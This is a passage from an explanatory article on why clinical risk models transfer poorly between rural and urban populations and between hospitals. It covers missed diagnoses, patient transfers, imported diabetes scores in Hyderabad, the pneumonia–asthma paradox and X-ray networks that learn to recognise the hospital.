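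Family doctors in Britain can record a symptom as a code or in free text, which researchers often cannot see. *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss* finds that leaving out the free text can inflate the apparent cancer risk of alarm symptoms, but probably not of vaguer symptoms such as abdominal pain.

### When the diagnosis never comes

Some patients with a disease are never diagnosed, and a model's developers will count them as healthy. Suppose that 10% of people develop a disease in both rural and urban areas, but doctors diagnose 60% of rural cases and 90% of urban cases, with no false diagnoses in either.

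| Per 1,000 people | True cases | Recorded cases | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| City | 100 | 90 | 10 |

A model built on the rural records predicts an average risk of 6%. In the city, the recorded rate is 9% and the true rate is 10%, so the model underpredicts recorded disease by a third and actual disease by 40%.

The error starts in the rural label, the outcome variable the developers used, which misses 40 cases. Because the model reproduces that label perfectly, its predictions are 4 percentage points too low. Validation in the city shows only 3 of those points, because the city's label also misses cases, 10 in total.

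Moving a model from the city to the country is riskier. A city model that predicts an average risk of 9% in a rural population is much closer to the truth than the local records, which show 6%, even though it appears to overpredict by half. A rural hospital that recalibrated the model to those records would lower the average prediction to 6% and make the model less accurate.

The AUC would hardly register any of this. If there are no false diagnoses, then for any patient:

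recorded risk = true risk × chance that a case is diagnosed

When everyone with the disease has the same chance of being diagnosed, missed diagnoses don't change the order in which patients are ranked by risk. Suppose the model's true AUC is 0.80, and the rural records list 940 people as healthy, 40 of whom have the disease. The model ranks a diagnosed case above a truly healthy person 80% of the time, but above a missed case only half the time. The measured AUC is therefore (900 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.50) / 940, or 0.79, compared with 0.80 using the city's records.

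The problem is worse when the chance of diagnosis varies within a district. Suppose half the rural population lives near a clinic, where doctors diagnose 80% of cases, and half lives far away, where they diagnose 40%. If the true risk is 10% for both groups, the recorded risks are 8% and 4%. A model that includes the patient's postcode, or anything else related to distance, will rank remote patients as lower risk. Shifting all the predictions up or down cannot correct the ranking.

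### Missing records and a model for childhood asthma

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic looked for a link between sparse medical records and poor predictions in two models that estimate whether a child will have an asthma attack within a year. They judged each household's socioeconomic status from the home's value, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, then compared the lowest quarter with everyone else.

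The main measure was the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of attacks the model misses and the share of children without an attack whom it wrongly flags. For the first model, the rate was 0.53 among poorer children and 0.39 among the rest, a ratio of about 1.35. For the second, it was 0.54 and 0.43, a ratio of 1.25. Random guessing gives 0.5, so neither model did better than chance for the poorer children.

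Their records were also less complete. In the data used to build the models, asthma severity was missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of the others. Among children who met the criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorer group had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Access may be part of the reason. Poorer families were less likely to have an account on the clinic's online portal, and children in families without one more often lacked a score for how well their asthma was controlled.

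However, the test data included only 15 poorer children, 8 of whom had an attack. The first model predicted 3 of those 8 attacks, compared with 17 of 29 among the other children. If it had predicted two more, its sensitivity would have been slightly higher for the poorer children than for the others. The gap in undiagnosed asthma comes from comparing 4 of 34 children in one group with 11 of 112 in the other. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they did not show that the missing data caused the errors. All the children attended one practice in one Minnesota county, so the study is evidence about household circumstances, not about moving a model between rural and urban populations.

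*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a later study using the same housing measure, found a similar pattern. Dementia models mostly had higher balanced error rates for people of lower status, in both a research cohort and a routine-care cohort. The study attributes this partly to the small number of such people in the data.

The pattern isn't universal. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) built models of childhood obesity from records in the Philadelphia area that worked somewhat better for Black children and for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They think this is because the most predictive combinations of diagnoses were more common in those groups. But the study included only children with body measurements from two suitable visits, and about 90% of the original matched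 pairs failed the criteria. This probably excluded many of the children with the patchiest records before testing.

### Patients who leave by ambulance

Small hospitals send many of their sickest patients to other hospitals. *The association between interhospital transfer and sepsis guideline adherence* (Wymore, Santos León and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,191 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who came to 23 rural emergency departments in the American Midwest between 2016 and 2019. The departments transferred 30% of them.

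| | Admitted locally (832) | Transferred (359) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 37% | 18% |
| Most severe organ failure (SOFA score of 8 or more) | 2.5% | 13.1% |
| On a ventilator in the emergency department | 5% | 20% |
| Treated there without a physician | 2% | 13% |
| Blood cultures taken within three hours | 76% | 67% |
| Died in hospital | 8.7% | 11.6% |

The difference in blood cultures disappeared once the researchers adjusted for severity, staffing and other factors, and the difference in deaths could be due to chance. The difference in severity is large. The training data for a model built on the rural hospitals' inpatients would include many very old people and few with organ failure, so the model would have to extrapolate to the critically ill patients of a city hospital.

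Transferring patients can also leave their outcomes out of the first hospital's records. Of the 112 deaths in the study, 41 were among transferred patients. Wymore and colleagues could count them because the receiving hospitals belonged to the same network. A rural hospital with only its own files would count 71 deaths, and a developer might code the other 41 patients as having left alive. The death rate would then appear to be 6% instead of 9.6%. Even the higher figure may be incomplete, because the researchers had to exclude patients who went to hospitals outside the network.

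The receiving hospital, in contrast, may have no record of a referred patient's earlier care, as *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* points out. If the rural team has already given fluids, the first blood pressure in the city hospital's record may be close to normal. A model that relies on first blood pressure would then rate a very sick patient as moderately sick.

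Factors other than illness also affect which patients are transferred between hospitals. *Emergency Department Boarding, Inpatient Census, and Interhospital Transfer Acceptances* covers 26,020 transfer requests. Requests from rural hospitals succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 63% for urban hospitals. For requests from emergency departments, the article's counts give acceptance rates of 58% for rural departments and 65% for urban ones. The article says that rural emergency departments did better, but the percentages it gives there are the emergency departments' share of all accepted requests. Insurance also affects transfers. Holzman, Aaron and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Facility Emergency Department Transfers for Non-Contracted Insurance Status*, examined patients whom a large hospital in the Phoenix area transferred out because it had no contract with their insurer. Such a hospital's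 inpatient data under-represent people with certain insurance, however ill they are.

### Are rural records less complete?

In the best recent comparison, rural residents, especially those in larger rural towns, had more in their health records relative to their insurance claims than people in city centres did, which suggests that rural records are not generally thinner. For *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) matched the health records of 246,128 volunteers in a national research programme to their claims from 2011 to 2021. Neither source was close to complete, as 59% of all recorded activity fell in months when only one of the two showed anything.

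People in cities may have more places to get care, so their records may be spread over several systems. A rural patient who gets all their care from one clinic has a single, fairly complete file. A model built on rural records might therefore use a patient's whole medication history, and then be applied to city patients whose prescriptions are partly recorded in another hospital's system.

But Yang and colleagues compared two records of care that people had received, so neither would include the farm woman's year of untreated breathlessness. Claims also leave out people without insurance, which makes the health records look more complete by comparison. Rural records may well describe patients' care accurately but their illnesses poorly.

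### When treatment changes the outcome

Access to care changes patients' outcomes as well as their records. Suppose a condition kills 30% of patients without an operation and 10% with it. If 90% of patients in the city have the operation, 12% die. If only 40% have it in rural areas, 22% die. A model trained in the city would predict a 12% risk of death for a rural patient, and a doctor who trusted that figure might not think a transfer urgent. This is a conditional shift, and it would occur even if the records were perfect.

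Verma and colleagues tried to separate the effects of where heart failure patients live and where they are treated. Steinzor reports their results for 735,460 people with the form of heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly. All were on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for Americans over 65, and left hospital alive between 2013 and 2021. The table compares rural patients treated in urban hospitals with two other groups. An odds ratio above 1 means the event was more common among the rural patients in urban hospitals.

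| Odds ratio | Against rural patients in rural hospitals | Against urban patients in urban hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a cardiologist in hospital | 2.02 | 1.38 |
| Died within 90 days | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Died within a year | 0.91 | No significant difference |
| Readmitted for heart failure within a year | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Rural patients treated in urban hospitals did better than those treated in rural ones, and were more likely to be taking several of the recommended drugs 90 days later. They were less likely to have a follow-up visit within 14 days, perhaps because the hospital was far from home. They had 10% higher odds of dying in the first 30 days than urban patients in the same hospitals, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the year.

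The effects on mortality are modest. An odds ratio of 0.94 lowers a 10% risk to about 9.5%. The effects are also uncertain, because rural patients who get to an urban hospital may have more money or family support than those who stay at a rural one, which would make urban hospitals look better than they are. In a registry of 774,419 American heart failure patients, mortality was similar at rural and urban hospitals, but the estimate for deaths within 30 days of discharge was too imprecise to rule out a difference of this size.

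At the same urban hospitals, rural patients died sooner than urban patients but were readmitted less often. Verma and colleagues think the lower readmission rate may reflect barriers to care rather than better health. Models built on the urban patients would therefore tend to predict too few early deaths and too many readmissions for rural patients.

Adding more clinical predictors might not close the gap. Zeitler (2023), in *The role of comorbidities, medications, and social determinants*, followed 389,528 Medicare patients after a heart failure admission. Within 30 days of discharge, 6.3% of rural patients and 5.7% of urban patients had died. After adjustment for other illnesses and heart failure drugs, rural patients still had 20% higher odds of death. If an urban patient's risk is 5.7%, a rural patient with the same illnesses and drugs would have a risk of about 6.8%.

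Rural patients can receive nearly the same treatment as other patients. In *Differences in guideline directed medical therapy for rural and non-rural Veterans*, Steverson, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied veterans with heart failure who use the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national health system. They found that rural patients had only 6% lower odds than non-rural patients of being in the top tenth for comprehensive drug treatment. They suggest that even this small gap may come from differences in access to the system's cardiologists and larger hospitals.

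## How do income, living conditions and lifestyle change what predicts disease?

Besides differing in their access to doctors, rural and urban people may eat different food, do different work and have different amounts of money. These differences can change how common risk factors are (a shift in case mix) and how much risk goes with a given recorded value (a conditional shift).

In *Association between diabetes and cause-specific mortality in rural and urban China*, Bragg, Holmes and colleagues (2017) followed 512,869 adults in five rural and five urban areas for about seven years. They found differences in case mix between the two settings. Diabetes was half as common in the rural areas (4.1%) as in the urban ones (8.1%). Among people without diabetes, those in rural areas had a lower body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) and were about 25% more physically active.

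But diabetes was more dangerous in rural areas. After adjustment for age, sex, education, smoking, drinking, activity and BMI, rural people with diabetes died at 2.17 times the rate of rural people without it, compared with 1.83 times in cities. In a survival model, diabetes would therefore have a weight of 0.77 for rural people and 0.60 for urban people. If used in rural areas, the urban model would underestimate the death rate of people with diabetes, relative to similar people without it, by about 16%.

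Differences in severity and treatment probably explain some of the gap. Blood sugar averaged 234 mg/dL in rural people with diabetes and 216 mg/dL in urban ones, so a yes-or-no entry for diabetes meant more serious disease in rural areas. Among people already diagnosed, 7% used insulin in rural areas and 18% in cities. Ketoacidosis or coma, which insulin can usually prevent, caused 16% of deaths among rural people with diabetes and 4% among urban ones. Under-diagnosis is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tested everyone's blood sugar.

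The size of the shift also depends on the outcome. For deaths from chronic kidney disease, the ratio was 18.7 in rural areas and 6.8 in cities, but the ratio for cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly. A model of cardiovascular death developed in cities might therefore keep the same weight for diabetes in rural areas, while a model of death from any cause would need a larger one.

### How an unmeasured cause changes the risk

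Suppose a model predicts diabetes from BMI but does not record physical work. Among people with a BMI of 27, let the ten-year risk be 12% for those who sit all day and 6% for those who do heavy work, in the city and the country alike. The model can learn only the average:

risk at BMI 27 = 12% × share who sit + 6% × share who do heavy work

If 80% of these people sit all day in the city and 30% do in the country, the average risk is 10.8% in the city and 7.8% in the country. A model built in the city would overpredict the rural risk by 38%, even though physical work protects people equally in both places. Recording physical work would turn this conditional shift into a difference in case mix, because people with the same recorded values would then have the same risk everywhere. Unrecorded exposure to smoke from cooking fires, farm chemicals or polluted air would cause the same problem if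 it affected the outcome and differed between places.

Omitting a cause of disease from a model matters less if the other predictors capture most of its effect. *Individual and Contextual Socioeconomic Position on Type 2 Diabetes Risk in LMICs* (Fahimi, Alrubayyi and colleagues, 2026) combined household surveys of about 1.09 million people in 14 low- and middle-income countries. People in white-collar jobs, who tend to do less physical work, had 1.80 times everyone else's odds of diabetes. In a model that also included age, BMI, smoking, wealth and neighbourhood, the ratio was only 1.16, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Adding job type to a model that already has those predictors would probably improve it little, at least when jobs are classified this crudely.

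### Risk factors that hardly vary

A model cannot estimate the effect of a risk factor that almost nobody in the development population has. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of prediction models for hypertension risks*, built separate models for rural men and women in Henan province, China. In their development data, 62% of men smoked but only 9 of 2,943 women did. The widely used Framingham score for hypertension, developed in the United States, includes smoking, but neither of their models does. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the low smoking rate among women. That explains the women's model but not the men's, for which smoking was a candidate predictor but was left out of the final version.

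Income had a similar problem because more than 90% of participants were in the lowest of three bands. Only the women's main model included diet. In that model, eating more fruit and vegetables was associated with a 13% lower rate of hypertension, but the difference could be due to chance.

These omissions did little visible harm locally. The main models had an AUC of 0.77 for both men and women in other areas covered by the same rural study. The women's model would be harder to justify in a city where many women smoke, because it would give a smoker and a non-smoker the same risk if their other predictors were the same.

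### Rural areas are not always healthier, or less healthy

The relation between rural residence and disease varies from country to country, so adding "rural" as a predictor may not capture all these differences. The worldwide figures below come from *Lifestyle and clinical risk factors in relation with the prevalence of diabetes*, an Indonesian study, and those for Bangladesh from *Rural and urban differences in the prevalence and determinants of Type-2 diabetes*. The American figures count only diagnosed cases and come from *Geographic and Sociodemographic Patterns in Prevalence of Diagnosed Diabetes, US, 2021–2024*, an analysis of a survey of 119,160 adults by Yell, Asiedu-Danso and colleagues (2026).

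| Population | Diabetes in rural areas | Diabetes in urban areas |
|---|---|---|
| World | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| China (Bragg and colleagues) | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| Bangladesh | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.3% |

The American pattern is common in rich countries. *Contextualization of Diabetes*, which summarises reviews from OECD members, finds that type 2 diabetes tends to be more common in their rural areas, partly because of obesity and socioeconomic status. *Degree of urbanization and the prevalence of hypertension and diabetes mellitus* reports that both hypertension and diabetes are more common in the rural areas of South Korea's Gyeonggi Province.

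Rural-urban differences in obesity follow a similar pattern and change over time. According to *The Weight of Cardiovascular Diseases*, people in rural areas of high-income countries have had a higher average BMI than city residents since at least 1985. In South Asia, urban women's average BMI was 3.2 points above rural women's in 1985 but only 1.9 points above in 2017. The gap among women in sub-Saharan Africa widened over the same period, from 2.6 to 3.2 points. The weight a model gives to rural residence could therefore become outdated even if the model is used only where it was developed.

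The link between wealth and diabetes also varies between countries. In the 14 countries Fahimi and colleagues studied, richer households had 1.30 times the odds of diabetes compared with other households, after adjustment. In the United States, Yell and colleagues found that diabetes was more common among people below the poverty line (13.9%) than above it (9.3%). *Multiple long-term conditions as the next transition in the global diabetes epidemic* describes how the highest risk shifts from richer to poorer people, even in countries with a history of undernutrition.

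Rural populations can differ greatly, even within one country. In *Rural–Urban Disparities in State-Level Diabetes Prevalence Among US Adults, 2021*, Khavjou, Tayebali and colleagues (2025) compared 41 states and found that diabetes prevalence in rural areas ranged from 8.4% in Colorado to 21.3% in North Carolina. A model that treated all rural Americans alike would probably overestimate diabetes in rural Colorado and underestimate it in rural North Carolina.

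Much of the rural–urban gap may come from differences in case mix that a model's predictors can already capture. Rural areas had significantly more diabetes in 19 of the 41 states, but in only 7 after adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity. In Fahimi and colleagues' surveys, the odds ratio for urban residence fell from 1.22 to 1.09 when individual factors were added to a model with only neighbourhood factors.

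Some of the American gap remains among people with similar recorded values. Yell and colleagues found diabetes in 17.7% of obese rural adults and 15.0% of obese urban adults. They did not adjust for age, and rural residents were older, so this comparison probably exaggerates the conditional shift. But age cannot explain all of the overall gap, because diabetes was also more common in rural areas within each age group under 65. Among people aged 45 to 54, for example, 12.6% of rural residents and 9.6% of urban residents had diabetes. Above 65, the difference was not significant.

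### Language models disagree about rural children

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, also give different answers about what living in the country implies. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether a ten-year-old living in a city or one living in the country had the higher risk of obesity, with everything else equal. The researchers asked about six topics, including diet, sleep and family history, and took the majority answer from three attempts. Then they gave both children the same risk factor, such as sleeping less than nine hours a night, and asked again.

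The verdict changed in 22 of 42 cases (52.4%), compared with 8 of 42 when the two children differed in household income instead. Every question included both children, so the 52.4% does not measure the effect of replacing "urban" with "rural" in one child's description. Some changes may also be random, since language models can answer the same question differently. The experiment did not measure how often the majority verdict would have changed without a new risk factor.

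The models also differed in which child they chose. With the risk factor present, Claude and Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics, Grok on five and Gemini on four, while DeepSeek chose the urban child on four. The paper's abstract describes this as a split between Western and Chinese models, but Qwen is Chinese and its choices matched Claude's. The results for GLM, another Chinese model, are unclear because the paper's text reports that it chose the urban child on four topics, while a table lists it as mixed. All the questions were in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

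The question template did not name a country, so there was no single right answer. *Diminishing benefits of urban living for children and adolescents' growth and development* reports that average BMI differed by less than 1.4 points between urban and rural children in every country from 1990 to 2020. The chatbots gave judgements rather than risk estimates, so this was not a validation of a clinical prediction model. But a doctor who asked a chatbot about a patient could get a judgement based partly on the typical rural child in another country.

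### What an area deprivation score adds

Instead of a rural label, developers can use an area deprivation score, which measures how poor a neighbourhood is and gives every resident the same value. A clinic needs only the patient's address to look up the score, which may reflect causes that are hard to record, such as stress or the food on sale nearby. Fahimi and colleagues scored neighbourhoods by adding up the shares of residents who had no education, had no job or were poor, then divided the neighbourhoods into three equal groups. The odds of diabetes were 1.29 times as high in the most disadvantaged third as in the least disadvantaged third, even after adjustment for residents' own wealth, education, BMI and other characteristics.

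One objection to using a poverty score as a predictor is that it stands in for whatever accompanies poverty in the development population. Poverty may come with cheap processed food and long hours of sitting in one country, but with hunger and farm labour in another. A model developed in the first country would then raise the predicted risk for poor people in the second, when it should lower it.

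In the survey data, the direction of the link between neighbourhood disadvantage and diabetes depended on the analysis. When Fahimi and colleagues compared neighbourhoods within each country and pooled the results, people in the least disadvantaged areas had 2.14 times the odds of diabetes of those in the most disadvantaged. Their combined model gave higher odds for disadvantaged areas, and they advise readers to interpret the two results separately. Adjustment for individual characteristics does not explain the reversal, because the combined model already showed higher odds for disadvantaged areas (1.74) before that adjustment. A developer could hardly tell from these results whether a neighbourhood's disadvantage score should raise or lower a patient's predicted risk.

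The score also left most of the variation between neighbourhoods unexplained. Adding the score and urban residence to a model with no other predictors reduced the variance between neighbourhoods only from 1.32 to 1.28.

The association between individual social position and disease can also reverse. In the same surveys, people with more education had 0.53 times the odds of diabetes of those with less in South Africa, but 2.25 times the odds in Benin. A model from South Africa with education as its only predictor would therefore underestimate the odds ratio for more educated people in Benin by a factor of about four. Associations with social position can also differ within a country. *Income and obesity in an urban poor community* found that people with higher incomes had a lower BMI, contrary to the national survey.

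A local deprivation score may well still improve predictions where developers fitted the model. But when they move the model to a new area, they need to check the score's weight against outcomes there, as they would for rurality or distance to hospital.

### Imported diabetes scores in Hyderabad

Boutilier, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Stratification for Early Detection of Diabetes and Hypertension in Resource-Limited Settings*, tested American and British diabetes scores in the slums of Hyderabad, India. The scores were therefore moved from rich countries to a poor urban population, not from an urban population to a rural one. Community health workers had screened people at home or in tents, and the researchers used the records of the 2,278 who saw a doctor within two months. They also built new models on the same data.

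| Diabetes model | AUC |
|---|---|
| American score, unchanged | 0.643 |
| British score, unchanged | 0.657 |
| Either score, with weights refitted in Hyderabad | 0.671 |
| New logistic regression | 0.909 |
| New random forest | 0.910 |

Simplified versions of the imported scores, which a health worker could add up by hand, did even worse, with AUCs of 0.540 and 0.604. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that models from rich countries do not generalise well to poorer ones. Their abstract reports an improvement in AUC from 0.671 to 0.910, but the lower figure was measured after refitting. The new model's AUC is about 0.25 to 0.27 higher than those of the unchanged scores.

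Wrong weights explain little of the drop in performance. Refitting them raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, and it should have helped much more if the main problem were that age or BMI had a different effect in Hyderabad. The choice of algorithm mattered even less. Logistic regression did almost exactly as well as the random forest, although Boutilier and colleagues give advanced machine learning as one reason for their model's success.

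Most of the gain came with the new predictors. A blood sugar test added 0.13 to the AUC. Doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring blood sugar, so the test would probably help in Chicago or London too. A random forest using only the questionnaire reached an AUC of about 0.79, which is 87% of the full AUC. The questionnaire covered symptoms that the imported scores leave out, such as a dry tongue and frequent urination at night.

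The screening data also showed that 69% of people with diabetes and 29% of the others were taking some medication. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so medication use alone would give an AUC of (0.69 + 0.71) / 2, or 0.70, which is better than either imported score, even after refitting. The researchers did not know what the medicines were for. If some were diabetes drugs, the new model may have partly detected cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

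The testing method favoured the new model, but probably not by much. Boutilier and colleagues cross-validated it in the population used to develop it, whereas they applied the unchanged scores to a new population. The refitted scores had the same advantage as the new model but still reached only 0.671. How the new model would perform elsewhere is more uncertain. The researchers had no data from another city or from rural areas, and they warn that its accuracy could fall if the patients were different.

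It might even do worse among the rest of the people screened in Hyderabad. The 2,278 patients were about 4% of the 51,474 people whom health workers screened, and they were sicker than the rest. Age and weight separate patients less clearly in a group where most people look unwell, so case mix alone may have lowered the imported scores' AUC. The hypertension results fit this explanation. Nearly three quarters of the patients had hypertension, and the Framingham score, which had averaged an AUC of 0.80 in seven countries, reached 0.68 in Hyderabad and only 0.70 after refitting.

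Even so, the practical difference was large. At a specificity of 90%, the new diabetes model missed 17% of people with the disease, while the best imported score missed 79% after refitting. That is 620 fewer missed cases per 1,000 people with diabetes, not per 1,000 screenings as the abstract states. In the study, 37% of patients had diabetes, so screening 1,000 similar patients with the new model would miss about 230 fewer cases.

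To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would need to give the American and Indian models the same predictors and test both in both countries. Without that comparison, the Hyderabad study is good evidence that a cheap blood test and a few questions improve screening there, but weaker evidence that local living conditions made the imported scores fail. Jamileh, Elmewafy and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular Disease Screening Programs in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, reviewed 17 studies and concluded that locally adapted models generally outperform imported ones. Of the studies in their summary table, only the Hyderabad study compares the two kinds of model.

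## Can a model learn the habits of a hospital instead of the disease?

A model learns whatever patterns in its development data help predict the outcome, and some of those patterns come from the way a hospital works. The make of an X-ray machine, the timing of a blood test and the decision to send someone to intensive care can help predict who is ill or who will die. A model that relies on them may do well until it is used at a hospital with different habits.

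Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on outside data. They think developers should expect such failures. Developers can control some of the causes, but others are inherent in how clinical data arise.

### Mistakes that developers can avoid

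Overfitting is one avoidable cause of a drop in performance. Another is an information leak, where the development data contain something that a doctor using the model would not have. For example, developers of a model that predicts sepsis might use the record from admission until sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the whole stay for everyone else. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. The model can use these events to tell the two groups apart, but they usually won't have happened yet when a doctor uses the model on a patient's second day.

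Data leaks between training and test sets can also make a model look better in internal validation than it is. The developers of CheXNet, a neural network that reads chest X-rays, originally split their data by image rather than by patient, so X-rays of the same person could be in both sets. Even after this was corrected, the network did worse at other hospitals.

Definitions can also differ between hospitals. If two hospitals use different codes for the same blood test, a model that relies on the first hospital's code will find no results at the second. The last avoidable mistake Lasko and colleagues list is using a model to answer a question it was not built for, and their example is a famous set of pneumonia models.

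### Why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. All the patients had been admitted to one of 78 American hospitals, and about 11% died.

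A rule-learning program in the same project found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of death below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Admission to intensive care was not among the 46 predictors in the data, so its benefit looked like an effect of asthma.

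The pattern was real, but it described patients in hospital, and the researchers wanted to know who would be safe at home. Cooper and colleagues stated that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That was probably false for people with asthma, so a doctor who followed the model might have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

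The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. The researchers preferred logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer readable method to the same data. Its AUC was slightly higher than logistic regression's (0.857 vs. 0.843). In the resulting model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they suggest deleting such terms from the model or redrawing them by hand.

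Lasko and colleagues object that editing a few weights does not turn a model of survival under hospital care into a model of survival at home. The objection seems right, since no one can estimate the correct weight for asthma from data on inpatients. Caruana (2022) comes close to the same view in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the unedited model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

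External validation might not reveal the error. If other hospitals also send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the model will predict their inpatients' deaths accurately and pass the test.

### When intensive care is far away

The asthma pattern would not hold where patients cannot reach intensive care in time. In the invented example below, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 25% die without it.

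| | City | Rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma who get intensive care in time | 95% | 40% |
| Deaths among patients with asthma | 6% | 17% |
| Deaths among other pneumonia patients | 11% | 11% |

A model built in the city and used in the district would rank patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, when their risk is higher. A model moved from the district to the city would make the opposite mistake, predicting a 17% risk for patients with asthma whose risk is 6%. Neither model would predict their 25% risk without intensive care, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home.

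In the pneumonia data, Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if the hospital transferred them elsewhere, and excluded patients who arrived from another acute hospital. In the rural sepsis study, many of the deaths came after a transfer. Under the same rule, a model built on records from such hospitals could learn to associate any reason for a transfer, such as needing a ventilator, with survival.

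### How the hospital gets into the prediction

Even a developer who makes no mistakes has to deal with inherent differences between sites, which Lasko and colleagues explain with a causal diagram. The disease itself, such as the death of heart muscle in a heart attack, is at the centre. Arrows run from its causes, such as a blocked artery, to the disease, and from the disease to its effects, such as chest pain. The site, meaning a particular place and time, affects how common the causes are, because diet, exercise and medication vary from place to place.

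Doctors cannot see most of these things directly, so they rely on observations such as test results, images, notes and billing codes. In the diagram, the causes, the effects and the site all have arrows pointing to the observations. The site has one because each hospital has its own machines, staff and financial incentives. The site also influences which tests doctors order and when, so the mere presence of a result can be informative.

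Let C stand for the causes, E for the effects, O for the observations, T for the site and Y for the outcome. If a model could use the true causes and effects, knowing the site would add nothing:

P(Y | C, E, T) = P(Y | C, E)

A real model has only the observations, and for these the equation generally fails:

P(Y | O, T) ≠ P(Y | O)

A blood test for heart damage can be normal an hour after a heart attack begins, but a normal result six hours later is much more reassuring. If patients in a remote district usually arrive late, a normal first result indicates a lower risk there than in a city where people arrive within the hour. A model that has the result but not the time since the chest pain began will be wrong in at least one of the two places.

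The observations may also contain clues that let a sufficiently powerful model infer which hospital a patient is in. The model can then raise or lower the predicted risk to match that hospital's usual rate. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy cue rather than the intended medical relationship, and the cue may fail elsewhere.

### A neural network that recognised the hospital

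Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) provided the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and measured their AUC on new patients.

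| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. They also did worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but those differences could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

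The network trained on both hospitals had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but within either hospital it was no better than a network trained there alone. Its high AUC must therefore come from comparing patients across hospitals. Going by the overall prevalences, about 73% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC consisted of a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a patient without it at the NIH. A network could order all those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

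A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network classified portable X-rays at Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). Even a model trained and used at a single hospital could therefore learn to predict pneumonia from the department instead of from signs of the disease.

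To test whether differences in prevalence encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew new samples with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled data but was 0.641 in Indiana. The rise on pooled data is clear, but the apparent drop in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

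In the main experiment, the network's AUC fell from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled test had exaggerated its ability. Its AUC in Indiana was at least as high as within either training hospital, so moving it did not make it worse at reading X-rays. At a cut-off that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of the other X-rays in the pooled data, but in only 23% both in Indiana and at the NIH, one of the training hospitals.

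Part of the difference in prevalence came from the data rather than from disease. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. At Mount Sinai, the researchers also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. They did not compare rural with urban hospitals, but a developer who pooled images from a city referral hospital and several rural clinics could get a misleadingly high AUC in the same way. Reporting the AUC separately for each clinic would reveal the problem.

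### Newer models pick up the same signals

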